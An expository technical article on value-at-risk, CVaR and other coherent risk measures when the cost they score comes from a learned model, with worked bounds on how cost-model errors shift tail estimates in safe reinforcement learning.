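# Tail risk measures when the cost is learned

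## What is a tail risk measure, and what changes when the cost is learned?

A tail risk measure scores an uncertain cost by its worst outcomes instead of its average. The two best known are value-at-risk (VaR), the cost threshold that only a chosen fraction of outcomes exceed, and conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average cost over that worst fraction. Both come from finance and insurance, where CVaR is also called expected shortfall. Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, describe CVaR as a gold standard in banking regulation. They also note that it now gets a lot of attention in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error to collect reward. One of their examples is planning the shortest path to an organ in surgery, where a shorter route is not worth taking if it grazes an artery.

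A bank can eventually count its losses in money, but there is no such count for a harmful chatbot answer or a swerve that frightens a passenger. Somebody has to build a function that assigns these a cost, usually by fitting a model to people's ratings, choices or behaviour, and the tail measure is then computed from the model's output. Most of the theory assumes that the cost is known. It remains valid when the cost is learned, but its results then apply to the model's estimates, not necessarily to the true cost.

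### A system that rarely does harm

Suppose one in 10,000 requests to a system causes a harm of cost 1,000, and all the others cost 0. The mean cost is 0.0001 × 1,000 = 0.1 per request. A system that wastes 0.1 on every request and never hurts anybody has the same mean, so telling the two apart requires a different number.

Write $C$ for the cost of a random request and $\alpha$ for the tail mass, the fraction of worst outcomes that matter, so that $\alpha = 0.01$ means the worst 1%. VaR is a quantile of the cost:

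$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(C) = \min\{t : P(C \le t) \ge 1-\alpha\}.$$

At $\alpha = 0.01$, VaR is the smallest value that the cost of at least 99% of requests does not exceed. In the example it is 0, because 99.99% of requests have zero cost, and it would still be 0 if the harm had a cost of a billion. CVaR is the average cost of the worst 1% of requests. In a typical set of 10,000 requests, the worst 100 include one with a cost of 1,000 and ninety-nine with a cost of 0, so the CVaR is 10, a hundred times the mean.

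(Readers who go to the literature should expect two other conventions. Many papers quote a confidence level, so that their 0.99 is a tail mass of 0.01, and much of the finance literature counts profits, which flips the signs.)

### Three formulas for CVaR

The line-them-up recipe has an exact version, which Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, prove for any distribution with a finite tail average. CVaR is the average of the worst quantiles:

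$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha \mathrm{VaR}_u(C)\,du.$$

In the example, $\mathrm{VaR}_u$ is 1,000 for $u$ below 0.0001 and 0 from there on. The integral is 0.1, and dividing by 0.01 gives 10.

A second formula made CVaR practical to optimise. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, were choosing investment portfolios, and they showed that

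$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \min_t \left\{ t + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(C-t)_+\big] \right\},$$

where $(x)_+$ is $x$ if positive and 0 otherwise. One can think of $t$ as a deductible and of the second term as the expected excess over it, marked up by a factor $1/\alpha$. For $t$ between 0 and 1,000 the expression in the example is $t + 100 \times 0.0001 \times (1000 - t)$, or $10 + 0.99t$. For negative $t$ it is $10 - 99t$. The minimum is 10, at $t = 0$, and that minimising $t$ is the VaR. So nobody has to find the VaR first; it drops out as a by-product. The expression is also convex in $t$, and an average over samples can stand in for the expectation. With losses that are linear in the decision, as for a portfolio, minimising over $t$ and the decision together becomes a linear program.

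The third formula, the reweighting form, brings in an adversary who may multiply the probability of each outcome by a factor $\xi$:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \max_{\xi}\ \mathbb{E}[\xi C] \quad \text{subject to} \quad 0 \le \xi \le \frac{1}{\alpha},\quad \mathbb{E}[\xi] = 1.$$

At $\alpha = 0.01$ the largest factor is 100. The adversary does best by raising the harm's probability from one in 10,000 to one in 100 and shrinking every other probability by about 1%, which makes the expected cost 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 again. Godbout and Durand call $1/\alpha$ a "perturbation budget" and point out that an outcome with probability zero stays at zero because the factors multiply.

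Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, extended this to sequential decisions. Their adversary can multiply the transition probabilities at each step by some factor, as long as the product of the factors along any path is at most $\eta$. The worst expected total cost it can cause equals the CVaR of the total cost at $\alpha = 1/\eta$. Minimising CVaR therefore gives some protection against wrong probabilities. It does not protect against wrong costs, because Chow and colleagues take the cost as a given function of state and action. If a learned cost assigns 0 to a harm, the harm adds nothing to the expected cost even when the adversary makes it a hundred times likelier.

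How the two measures move with $\alpha$ in the example:

| Tail mass α | Largest factor 1/α | VaR | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0 | 100 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 0.00001 | 100,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

At $\alpha = 1$, CVaR is the mean, and as $\alpha$ shrinks it rises to the worst possible cost. Acerbi and Tasche prove that CVaR is continuous in $\alpha$ for any distribution, whereas VaR can jump, as it does from 0 to 1,000 in the example.

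A fourth widely used formula defines CVaR as the mean cost given that the cost is at least the VaR, $\mathbb{E}[C \mid C \ge \mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(C)]$. This is correct for continuous distributions, and Rockafellar and Uryasev explicitly assumed continuity for simplicity. But in the example, the VaR is 0 and every request costs at least 0, so the formula returns the plain mean, 0.1. Changing "at least" to "more than" returns 1,000. The correct CVaR is 10, so the first version is 100 times too low and the second is 100 times too high. Acerbi and Tasche treat the general case, in which a harm of size $N$ with probability $p$ smaller than $\alpha$ has a CVaR of $Np/\alpha$, while the mean from the VaR upwards is only $Np$. Their definition avoids the problem by counting only as much of the probability exactly at the threshold as is needed to fill the tail. Recent work such as *On the Generalization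 and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) still opens with the conditional mean as its definition, then gives the minimisation formula as the version that doesn't require continuity. The distinction matters for safety costs because most requests have a cost of exactly zero.

### Coherence

What should one ask of a risk measure $\rho$ in general? The usual answer is a list of four properties, and a measure that has them all is coherent. In the cost convention of Bäuerle and Glauner (2020), in *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures*, they are:

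- Monotonicity: if $C_1 \le C_2$ in every case, then $\rho(C_1) \le \rho(C_2)$.
- Translation invariance: $\rho(C + m) = \rho(C) + m$ for a fixed amount $m$. A handling fee of 3 on every request takes the CVaR in the example from 10 to 13.
- Positive homogeneity: $\rho(\lambda C) = \lambda\rho(C)$ for $\lambda \ge 0$. A change of currency changes the risk by the exchange rate and nothing else.
- Subadditivity: $\rho(C_1 + C_2) \le \rho(C_1) + \rho(C_2)$. Putting two risks together never creates more risk than the sum of the parts.

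CVaR has all four properties. VaR lacks the last, as a construction from Acerbi and Tasche shows. Take two harms of cost 1,000, each with probability 0.006, that never happen together. At $\alpha = 0.01$, each has a VaR of 0. The probability that one of them happens is 0.012, which is above 0.01, so their sum has a VaR of 1,000. The CVaR is 600 for each harm and 1,000 for the sum, which is less than the 1,200 from adding the two separately. An auditor who uses VaR to check a service one module at a time can therefore pass every module of a service that fails as a whole. In the running example, a hundred separate one-in-10,000 harms, no two on the same request, could accumulate before the VaR at 0.01 rose above zero.

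### Distortion and spectral measures

VaR, CVaR and the mean belong to one family, and the family makes it easy to see which members are coherent. A distortion function $g$ rises from $g(0) = 0$ to $g(1) = 1$. For a cost that is never negative, the distortion risk measure it generates is

$$\rho_g(C) = \int_0^\infty g\big(P(C > x)\big)\,dx,$$

and costs that can go negative add a mirror-image term. With $g(u) = u$ this is the ordinary mean. Any other $g$ bends the probabilities before the integration. In the running example $P(C > x)$ is 0.0001 for every $x$ from 0 up to 1,000, so the whole measure collapses to $1000 \times g(0.0001)$ and the choice of measure comes down to what $g$ does to one small number.

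| Measure | g(u) | Value in the example | g concave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | u | 0.1 | yes |
| VaR at 0.01 | 1 if u > 0.01, otherwise 0 | 0 | no |
| CVaR at 0.01 | min(u/0.01, 1) | 10 | yes |
| Half mean, half CVaR | average of the two | 5.05 | yes |
| Square root | √u | 10 | yes |
| Worst case | 1 if u > 0 | 1,000 | yes |

CVaR corresponds to $g(u) = \min(u/\alpha, 1)$. We can check this by splitting the integral at $v = \mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(C)$. For $x < v$, $P(C > x)$ is greater than $\alpha$, so $g$ equals 1 and this part contributes $v$. For $x \ge v$, $P(C > x)$ is at most $\alpha$, so $g$ divides it by $\alpha$ and this part contributes $\frac{1}{\alpha}\int_v^\infty P(C > x)\,dx = \frac{1}{\alpha}\mathbb{E}[(C-v)_+]$. The sum is the Rockafellar–Uryasev expression at $t = v$, where it reaches its minimum.

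Every distortion measure has the first three coherence properties. It has the fourth exactly when $g$ is concave, meaning that its slope never increases. Bäuerle and Glauner state the result, and *Systemic Risk* (2019) credits it to Wirch and Hardy in 2001. One direction needs only two events, $A$ and $B$, each of probability $u$, which overlap with probability $u - \varepsilon$, so that at least one of them happens with probability $u + \varepsilon$. Let each event cost 1. Separately their risks are $g(u)$ and $g(u)$. The risk of the total is $g(u+\varepsilon) + g(u-\varepsilon)$, since the total exceeds 0 when either event happens and exceeds 1 only when both do. Subadditivity therefore requires

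$$g(u+\varepsilon) + g(u-\varepsilon) \le 2g(u),$$

and for an increasing function this, holding at every $u$ and $\varepsilon$, is concavity. VaR breaks it at $u = \alpha$, where the left side is 1 and the right side 0. For the converse, one can build any continuous concave $g$ as a weighted mixture of the CVaR functions $\min(u/\alpha, 1)$ at different $\alpha$, and a mixture of coherent measures is coherent. *Submodular risk measures* (2026) adds a further characterisation. A stronger relative of subadditivity, called submodularity, compares two costs with their case-by-case maximum and minimum, and among coherent measures that depend only on the distribution of the cost, the ones that satisfy it are exactly the concave distortions.

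The slope of $g$ has a meaning of its own: it is the weight $\phi(u)$ that the measure puts on each quantile,

$$\rho_\phi(C) = \int_0^1 \phi(u)\,\mathrm{VaR}_u(C)\,du.$$

Acerbi (2001), in *Risk Aversion and Coherent Risk Measures*, introduced measures of this form as spectral risk measures. He proved that they are coherent if and only if the weights are non-negative, integrate to 1 and never fall as outcomes get worse. His summary is that "a measure is coherent if it assigns bigger weights to worse cases". CVaR weights the worst $\alpha$ equally, at $1/\alpha$, and gives the rest nothing. The half-and-half measure in the table has weight 50.5 on the worst 1% and 0.5 elsewhere. VaR is an infinitely tall spike at $\alpha$ with no weight on anything worse, which Acerbi regards as about as far from a sensible attitude to risk as one can get. (The worst-case measure is coherent too, but its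 $g$ jumps at zero and so has no weight function; under Bäuerle and Glauner's definition it is not spectral.)

Within these limits, the theory does not determine which measure is best. CVaR and the square-root measure both give 10 for the running example, but for a one-in-a-million harm with the same cost of 1,000, CVaR gives 0.1 and the square-root measure gives 1. Choosing between them means deciding how much very rare harms should count, which Acerbi leaves to the decision-maker.

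All coherent measures, including those outside the distortion family, share the structure of the reweighting form. Under a mild continuity condition, each one equals the worst expected cost over some set of probability distributions, as Bäuerle and Glauner set out. The set differs from measure to measure, but it never contains an alternative cost function.

### Rewards, costs and a budget

In safe reinforcement learning the cost usually enters through a constrained Markov decision process. At each step the system is in a state $s$ and takes an action $a$. It collects a reward $r(s,a)$, incurs a cost $c(s,a)$ and moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on $s$ and $a$. The rule by which it picks actions is its policy, $\pi$. Over a horizon of $H$ steps, the standard problem, as in *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is

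$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{H} r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{H} c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d,$$

where $d$ is the budget.

Subtracting the cost from the reward lets a system trade one for the other. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a penalty of 100 for a collision. If colliding raises the expected reward by more than 100, the system will collide. A badly scaled penalty or a poor forecast of future reward has the same effect. A separate budget for the cost prevents this trade, at least on average.

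*From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a policy can meet its expected budget and still take isolated unsafe actions. It proposes a run-time check that compares the cost of each proposed action with a threshold derived from the remaining budget. Another remedy is a tail constraint, which replaces the expectation with CVaR and requires $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha \le d$. If the running example is treated as a one-step process with a budget of 1 per request, its mean of 0.1 meets the budget but its CVaR of 10 does not. To satisfy the tail constraint, the system would have to reduce its harms to one in 100,000 requests. Both remedies need a way to obtain the cost $c(s,a)$.

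### Where a learned cost comes from

We write $C$ for the true cost and $\hat{C}$ for the learned one. The most direct way to get $\hat{C}$ is to have people rate outcomes and fit a regression. Given outcomes $x_i$ with ratings $y_i$, we choose the function that minimises $\sum_i (\hat{C}(x_i) - y_i)^2$, which approximates the average rating of outcomes that the model represents similarly. The rating scale caps the ratings, so a five-point scale can't record that a harm is a thousand times worse than a nuisance.

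People often find it easier to compare than to score, so a second method shows them two outcomes and asks which is worse. The usual model, Bradley–Terry, sets the probability that they pick $a$ over $b$ as the worse one to

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\hat{C}(a) - \hat{C}(b))}}.$$

The model of the comparisons depends only on differences in cost. Adding 5 to every learned cost therefore leaves the fit unchanged, but it raises the CVaR by 5 because CVaR is translation invariant. A budget for such a cost has no meaning until someone fixes the cost's zero point.

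Demonstrations contain no judgements, only the behaviour of people who presumably know what they are doing. The method looks for a cost that makes this behaviour likely. For instance, it can assume that people follow a path $\tau$ with probability proportional to $e^{R(\tau) - \hat{C}(\tau)}$, where $R$ is the reward and $\hat{C}$ is the learned cost, and then choose $\hat{C}$ to maximise the likelihood of the paths they took. This assigns cost to whatever the demonstrators avoided despite its high reward. The result can reveal that a shortcut is bad, but it gives much less information about how bad, because a harm just large enough to deter the demonstrators and a harm a hundred times larger produce nearly the same demonstrations.

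A cost critic, by contrast, learns to forecast total future cost when a sensor or log already reports the cost of each step. The critic is a network $Q_C(s,a)$, trained so that its prediction at each step is close to the cost of that step plus its discounted prediction for the next: $Q_C(s,a) \approx c + \gamma Q_C(s',a')$, where $c$ is the step's cost, $s'$ and $a'$ are the next state and action, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor of at most 1. The forecast can be wrong even if every reported cost is correct. Some critics predict a set of quantiles, and averaging these over the tail gives a CVaR.

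### Three things that can be wrong

An operator wants the CVaR of the true cost $C$ under the distribution $P$ of requests the system will really meet. What the computer prints is an estimate $\hat{\rho}_n$ from $n$ samples of some other distribution $\hat{P}$, such as a simulator or last year's logs, with costs from $\hat{C}$. The gap splits into three:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}^{P}(C) - \hat{\rho}_n = \big(\mathrm{CVaR}^{P}(C) - \mathrm{CVaR}^{P}(\hat{C})\big) + \big(\mathrm{CVaR}^{P}(\hat{C}) - \mathrm{CVaR}^{\hat{P}}(\hat{C})\big) + \big(\mathrm{CVaR}^{\hat{P}}(\hat{C}) - \hat{\rho}_n\big).$$

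The first bracket is error in the cost of an outcome. If the model scores the harm at 400 instead of 1,000, the CVaR in the running example comes out at 4. The second is error in the probability of an outcome. If the harm hits one request in 5,000 among today's users and the logs still have it at one in 10,000, the true figure is 20 and the logs give 10. For a single rare harm the two are interchangeable, because the CVaR depends only on the product $Np$: a harm of 500 at one in 5,000 also scores 10, and nobody can tell from the score which factor is off. (They still call for different treatment, since bad luck with a known cost and doubt about the cost itself are not the same thing.)

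The third bracket is sampling error, which makes the estimated CVaR jump between widely separated values when harms are rare. A log of 1,000 requests has about a 90% chance of containing no harm, and the estimate is then 0. If it contains exactly one harm, the estimate is 100, the average cost of the worst 1%, or ten requests. The correct value is 10, which no sample of this size can produce.

More samples fix this last problem. Acerbi and Tasche prove that the average of the worst $\alpha$ of a sample converges to the CVaR with probability 1 as the sample grows. But the limit is the CVaR of the scores the model assigns, so a million more requests scored by the model that puts 400 on the harm will only bring the estimate closer to 4.

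## How far can an error in the learned cost move the tail estimate?

The effect of scoring the harm at 400 on the CVaR was easy to calculate because the error and the outcome it affected were both known. An operator usually knows less, perhaps only the model's average error on some test cases, and wants to know how wrong the tail estimate could be given that average.

### Three bounds

The reweighting form settles this in a few lines. Let $e = C - \hat{C}$ be the cost-model error, which is positive when the model underprices an outcome. Take the factors $\xi$ that give the highest expected true cost. The adversary could use the same factors against the learned cost, where something else might work even better, so $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\hat{C}) \ge \mathbb{E}[\xi\hat{C}]$. Hence

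$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) - \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\hat{C}) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[\xi C] - \mathbb{E}[\xi\hat{C}] \;=\; \mathbb{E}[\xi e] \;\le\; \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(|e|).$$

Swapping $C$ and $\hat{C}$ gives the same limit in the other direction. The tail estimate is therefore off by at most the average of the worst $\alpha$ of the errors. (For underestimates the limit is a little tighter: overpriced outcomes can't make the estimate too low, so one can set their errors to zero before taking the CVaR.)

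To use this with an ordinary error figure, we need a ceiling on $\mathbb{E}[\xi|e|]$. The factors average 1, so it is at most the largest error. They never exceed $1/\alpha$, so it is also at most $1/\alpha$ times the mean absolute error. Finally, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives $\mathbb{E}[\xi|e|] \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}[\xi^2]}\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[e^2]}$, and $\xi^2 \le \xi/\alpha$ makes the first root at most $1/\sqrt{\alpha}$. Together:

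$$\big|\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) - \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\hat{C})\big| \;\le\; \min\left\{\max|e|,\ \ \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}|e|,\ \ \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha}}\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[e^2]}\right\}.$$

*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) has all three as cases of one factor, $\alpha^{-1/p}$, for errors averaged as $p$-th powers.

Here are three models with the same mean absolute error of 0.1 in the running example, at $\alpha = 0.01$:

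| What the model does | Largest error | Mean error × 100 | Root-mean-square error × 10 | Actual change in CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores the harm as 0 | 1,000 | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| Adds 10 to the harm and to 99 harmless requests in 10,000 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Adds 0.1 to every request | 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |

In the first row, the model misses the harm entirely and the $1/\alpha$ bound is exact, so a mean error of 0.1 becomes a tail error of 10. In the last row, the same bound is 100 times the actual tail error. A test report that gives only the mean error doesn't distinguish these cases. The CVaR error from missing the harm also grows as the tail shrinks, reaching 1,000 at $\alpha = 0.0001$ with the mean error still at 0.1.

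Sometimes the only error figure available is the share $s$ of outcomes on which the learned cost is wrong by any amount. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* shows that if the true and learned costs both have a mean square of at most $M$, the CVaR moves by at most $2\sqrt{2Ms}/\alpha$. In the running example, $M$ is 100 and a missed harm makes $s$ equal to 0.0001, so the bound is 28, while the actual change is 10. Because the bound depends on the square root of $s$, making $s$ a hundred times smaller tightens the bound only tenfold. The paper proves that no better dependence on $s$ is possible without stronger assumptions about the tail.

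### Other distortion measures

For a measure with weights $\phi(u)$ on the quantiles, one can subtract quantile by quantile:

$$\rho_\phi(C) - \rho_\phi(\hat{C}) = \int_0^1 \phi(u)\,\big[\mathrm{VaR}_u(C) - \mathrm{VaR}_u(\hat{C})\big]\,du.$$

Escobar and Pflug (2018), in *The distortion principle for insurance pricing*, bound the difference by the largest weight times the average gap between the two sets of quantiles. That average gap is the Wasserstein distance between the two cost distributions. It never exceeds the mean absolute error, and it can be far smaller, because sorting the costs discards the information about which outcome had which cost. A model that gives the harm's score to a harmless request and scores the harm as 0 has a mean error of 0.2 and exactly the right CVaR. (It would be useless for deciding which request to refuse.)

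For CVaR, the largest weight is $1/\alpha$, the same factor as before. Measures used in practice can be less sensitive to error. Escobar and Pflug report the weights of a large reinsurer, which rise in steps from 0.84 on the lowest 85% of losses to 14.94 on the worst 0.4%, so a mean error of 0.1 could move that company's figure by about 1.5. They also prove that the bound can't be improved. For CVaR, adding $\varepsilon/\alpha$ to every loss in the worst fraction $\alpha$ produces an average error of $\varepsilon$ and reaches the bound, whatever the original loss distribution.

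Some measures have no largest weight. The square-root measure, for example, puts weight $1/(2\sqrt{u})$ on the quantile at $u$, which grows without limit towards the worst outcomes. If the learned cost misses a harm of size $N$ and probability $p$, the mean error is $Np$, but the measure changes by $N\sqrt{p}$. That change is 100 times the mean error for a one-in-10,000 harm and 1,000 times for a one-in-a-million harm, so no fixed multiple of the mean error can bound it.

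A root-mean-square bound can survive this, because it needs only the average squared weight to be finite. The Wang transform, a measure from insurance pricing, is the standard example. It uses

$$g(u) = \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(u) + \eta\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal and $\eta > 0$ sets the degree of caution. In words, it converts a probability to a position on the bell curve, moves it by $\eta$, and converts it back. With $z = \Phi^{-1}(u)$, the slope of $g$ is

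$$\phi(u) = e^{-\eta z - \eta^2/2}.$$

As $u$ goes to 0, $z$ goes to minus infinity and the weight grows without bound. Its mean square over all $u$ is still finite, because $\mathbb{E}[e^{-2\eta Z}] = e^{2\eta^2}$ for a standard normal $Z$, and multiplying by $e^{-\eta^2}$ gives $e^{\eta^2}$. The factor on the root-mean-square error is the square root of this, $e^{\eta^2/2}$.

| Measure | Factor on mean error | Factor on root-mean-square error | Error if the model misses the harm |
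|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| CVaR at 0.01 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Half mean, half CVaR | 50.5 | 5.1 | 5.05 |
| Wang, η = 1 | none | 1.65 | 3.3 |
| Wang, η = 2 | none | 7.4 | 43 |
| Square root | none | none | 10 |

The square-root measure fails even the second test, because its squared weight, $1/(4u)$, has an infinite integral. It needs a norm that gives even more weight to large errors. With fourth powers, the formula in Escobar and Pflug gives a factor of 1.14. *A Characterization of Law-Invariant and Coherent Risk Measures through Optimal Transport* (2025) extends this type of bound beyond distortion measures, to coherent measures that depend only on the distribution of the cost.

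### Predicted means understate the tail, and noise overstates it

These bounds don't give the direction of the error, but the usual way of fitting a cost model pushes the tail estimate down. Regression with squared error estimates the conditional mean $\mathbb{E}[C \mid X]$, the average cost of all outcomes that share the features $X$ available to the model. If the model matches this mean exactly, the CVaR of its predictions can't exceed the true CVaR.

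This also follows from the adversary argument. The predictions depend only on $X$, so the adversary's best factors against them can be chosen as a function $\xi(X)$. Since $\mathbb{E}\big[\xi(X)\,\mathbb{E}[C \mid X]\big] = \mathbb{E}[\xi(X)\,C]$, the same factors give the same expected value for the true cost, and other factors may give a higher one. Any coherent distortion measure with continuous $g$ is a mixture of CVaRs, so computing it from the predictions also gives a value at or below the true one.

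The size of the understatement depends on how well the features distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. If they don't distinguish them at all, the best prediction is 0.1 for every request, and the CVaR computed from these predictions is 0.1, while the true CVaR is 10. No model using those features has a lower squared error, so more training won't help. This is the worst case, because the CVaR of a cost that is never negative lies between the mean and the mean divided by $\alpha$. Exact conditional means preserve the mean, so they can't understate the CVaR by more than a factor of $1/\alpha$.

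If the model has a feature that marks one request in ten, with every harm among the marked ones, it predicts 1 for those and 0 for the rest, and the CVaR estimate is 1. If the feature marks one request in a hundred, the model predicts 10 for those and the estimate is 10, which is correct, even though the model gives the same prediction to 99 harmless requests for every harmful one. In this example, the estimate is correct only if the model narrows the harm down to a group no larger than the tail. A smaller tail therefore needs a finer model. At $\alpha = 0.001$, the same predictions still give 10, but the true CVaR is 100.

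Noise has the opposite effect. Suppose the scores are the true costs plus errors that average zero at every level of true cost. The true cost is then the conditional mean of the score, so the argument above, with scores and true costs swapped, shows that the CVaR of the scores is at least the true CVaR. If raters are off by +10 or −10 with equal chance, half the harmless requests score 10. The worst 1% of scores then contains 99 harmless requests at 10 for each harmful one at about 1,000, so the CVaR of the scores is 19.9. The mean is still 0.1, so a check on averages would not detect the error.

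Under ideal conditions, the tail estimate is too high when computed from the raw ratings and too low when computed from a perfect regression on them. In practice, a network fitted to limited data averages the costs of cases it can't tell apart, which lowers the estimate, and also carries noise from the fit, which raises it. Either effect may be larger. Rating errors also don't average zero at the top of a capped scale, because there a rating can only be too low.

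### Learning the whole distribution

A model can avoid averaging by predicting a distribution of costs for each request. If harmful requests look like all the others, it would give every request a one-in-10,000 chance of costing 1,000. Pooling these distributions restores the CVaR of 10.

Quantile regression is a common way to learn the quantile below which a fraction $\tau$ of costs fall. It trains with a loss of $\tau$ per unit for predicting too low and $1-\tau$ per unit for predicting too high. An implicit quantile network also takes $\tau$ as an input, so a single network can estimate every quantile.

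(Pooling matters here. With a model that identifies the harm perfectly, the harmful request has a CVaR of 1,000 and every other request 0. Averaging these request by request gives 0.1 again. In general, the average of separate CVaRs never exceeds the CVaR of the pooled costs.)

Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026), in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, use such a network as the cost critic in a safe reinforcement learning algorithm, and they prove how its errors affect the CVaR. Fix a policy, a state and an action. Let $F^{-1}(\tau)$ be the true quantile of the total discounted cost from there on, and $\hat{Z}(\tau)$ the network's estimate. If

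$$\int_0^1 \big(F^{-1}(\tau) - \hat{Z}(\tau)\big)^2\,d\tau \le \delta^2, \qquad\text{then}\qquad \big|\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha - \widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_\alpha\big| \le \frac{\delta}{\sqrt{\alpha}}.$$

This is the root-mean-square bound applied to quantiles, and the proof again uses Cauchy–Schwarz. An intermediate line of the proof gives a sharper bound than the theorem because it contains only the errors on the worst $\alpha$ of quantiles. The final step replaces these with the error over the whole distribution, which introduces the factor $1/\sqrt{\alpha}$. An operator who could measure the error inside the tail would avoid this factor, but that requires data from the tail.

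The theorem suggests adding a safety margin by training against $d - \delta/\sqrt{\alpha}$ to guarantee a budget $d$. Keswani and colleagues don't apply this margin. Computing $\delta$ would require the true distribution, and they argue that the error is small anyway because the critic's training loss quickly falls to a low level. This is weak evidence because a critic's targets include its own predictions, so a low loss shows mainly that the network is consistent with itself on the stored data. A harm that never occurred in those data adds nothing to the loss. The bound also applies only at a single state, so it doesn't show how such an error builds up along an episode.

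The experiments also use $\alpha = 0.5$, where the amplification is only 1.4. The margin would then stay below their budget of 25 as long as $\delta$ was below 17.7, whereas at $\alpha = 0.01$ $\delta$ would have to be below 2.5. The design has one protection against an inaccurate critic. The penalty on unsafe behaviour rises and falls with the CVaR of recent episodes' actual costs, not with the critic's forecasts.

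Predicting a distribution does not correct wrong labels. If raters wrongly put the harm at 400, the learned distribution will also put it at 400. An accurate distributional model also reproduces noise in the ratings, so if raters are off by 10 either way, it gives a tail estimate of 19.9. A regression on the mean would average out this noise, but it would average out the harm as well. With only single ratings, neither method can distinguish a rater's error from a real difference in cost. The extreme quantiles also get little training. When $\tau$ is drawn uniformly, as in this algorithm, only one draw in 10,000 falls above 0.9999, where all the harm lies in the running example.

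### Is VaR more robust than CVaR?

VaR might be safer than CVaR, which magnifies errors by up to $1/\alpha$. Researchers in finance have argued about this since Cont, Deguest and Scandolo (2010) tested how one extra loss changes each measure, in *Robustness and sensitivity analysis of risk measurement procedures*. They started with 1,000 loss scenarios for a derivatives portfolio, supplied by Société Générale, which gave a VaR of $8.887 million and a CVaR of $9.291 million at $\alpha = 0.01$. When they added one more loss, the CVaR grew in proportion to it, while the VaR moved by a limited amount however large the loss was. By their formula, a single new loss of $20 million adds about $1.1 million, or 12%, to the CVaR.

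Cont and colleagues generalised this using the statistician Frank Hampel's definition of robustness, under which an estimator is robust if a small change in the distribution of the data causes only a small change in the distribution of the estimate. They measure these changes by the Lévy distance, which stays small when only a tiny fraction of outcomes is altered, however large the alterations. VaR computed from past losses is robust wherever the quantile is unique, but CVaR and all other spectral measures are not. Since spectral measures are the only subadditive ones in the class they study, Cont and colleagues conclude that subadditivity and robustness conflict, and they would give up subadditivity. As a compromise they offer a trimmed average, the mean of $\mathrm{VaR}_u$ for $u$ between some $\alpha_1 > 0$ and $\alpha_2$, which drops the most extreme losses.

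Their results depend on the estimation method as well as the measure. A VaR computed by fitting a normal distribution to the losses responds to the square of a new loss, which makes it more fragile than a CVaR computed directly from the data.

Krätschmer, Schied and Zähle (2012), in *Comparative and qualitative robustness for law-invariant risk measures*, reject Hampel's criterion for robustness. Two distributions can be very close in the Lévy distance and have completely different tails, so the criterion in effect requires a risk measure to ignore the tail. They cite the financial crisis as a lesson in the consequences of doing so. Even the mean fails the criterion. They propose instead an index of robustness, which is at most 1 for convex measures. CVaR and the mean both have an index of 1, while the square-root measure has an index of one half. Their formula also gives the Wang transform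 an index of 1, even though its weights are unbounded, because every power of those weights has a finite average.

VaR loses much of its advantage when distance is measured by the average size of the errors. *What is the best risk measure in practice?* (2013) notes that the mean, VaR and CVaR are all continuous in the Wasserstein distance. Liu, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Robust distortion riskmetrics under Wasserstein ambiguity*, work out the worst case within a given Wasserstein distance for a very wide class of measures that includes VaR. In the running example, suppose the model scores 100 harmless-looking requests in 10,000 at 0 when each really costs 10. This mean error of 0.1 moves both VaR and CVaR by about 10. The true VaR at 0.01 is 10, because 101 requests in 10,000 have a positive cost, but the model's estimate is 0. The true CVaR is 19.9, and the model's estimate is 10.

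*On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* proves that an arbitrarily small disturbance can also shift VaR by a fixed amount when almost no outcomes lie near that threshold. Safety costs often have a wide gap of this kind between a mass of zeros and a few severe harms.

Another reply, from Embrechts, Schied and Wang (2018) in *Robustness in the Optimization of Risk Measures*, is their finding that in many simple problems the decision that minimises CVaR is generally robust to errors in the model, while the one that minimises VaR generally is not. Regulators differ on which measure to use. According to Ruodu Wang's *Robustness issues on risk measures*, the EU's Solvency II rules for insurers use VaR, the Swiss Solvency Test uses CVaR and the Basel IV banking rules use both.

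The case for using VaR with a learned safety cost looks weak, because VaR gets its stability from ignoring the size of rare harms, which is what the operator wants to know. The concern about errors in the learned cost is still fair. If the model assigns a cost of one million to one harmless request in 10,000, the CVaR at 0.01 rises by 10,000, and that error has to be dealt with. Trimming the worst 0.02% of scores would remove both the erroneous score and the real harm, leaving a trimmed average of 0.

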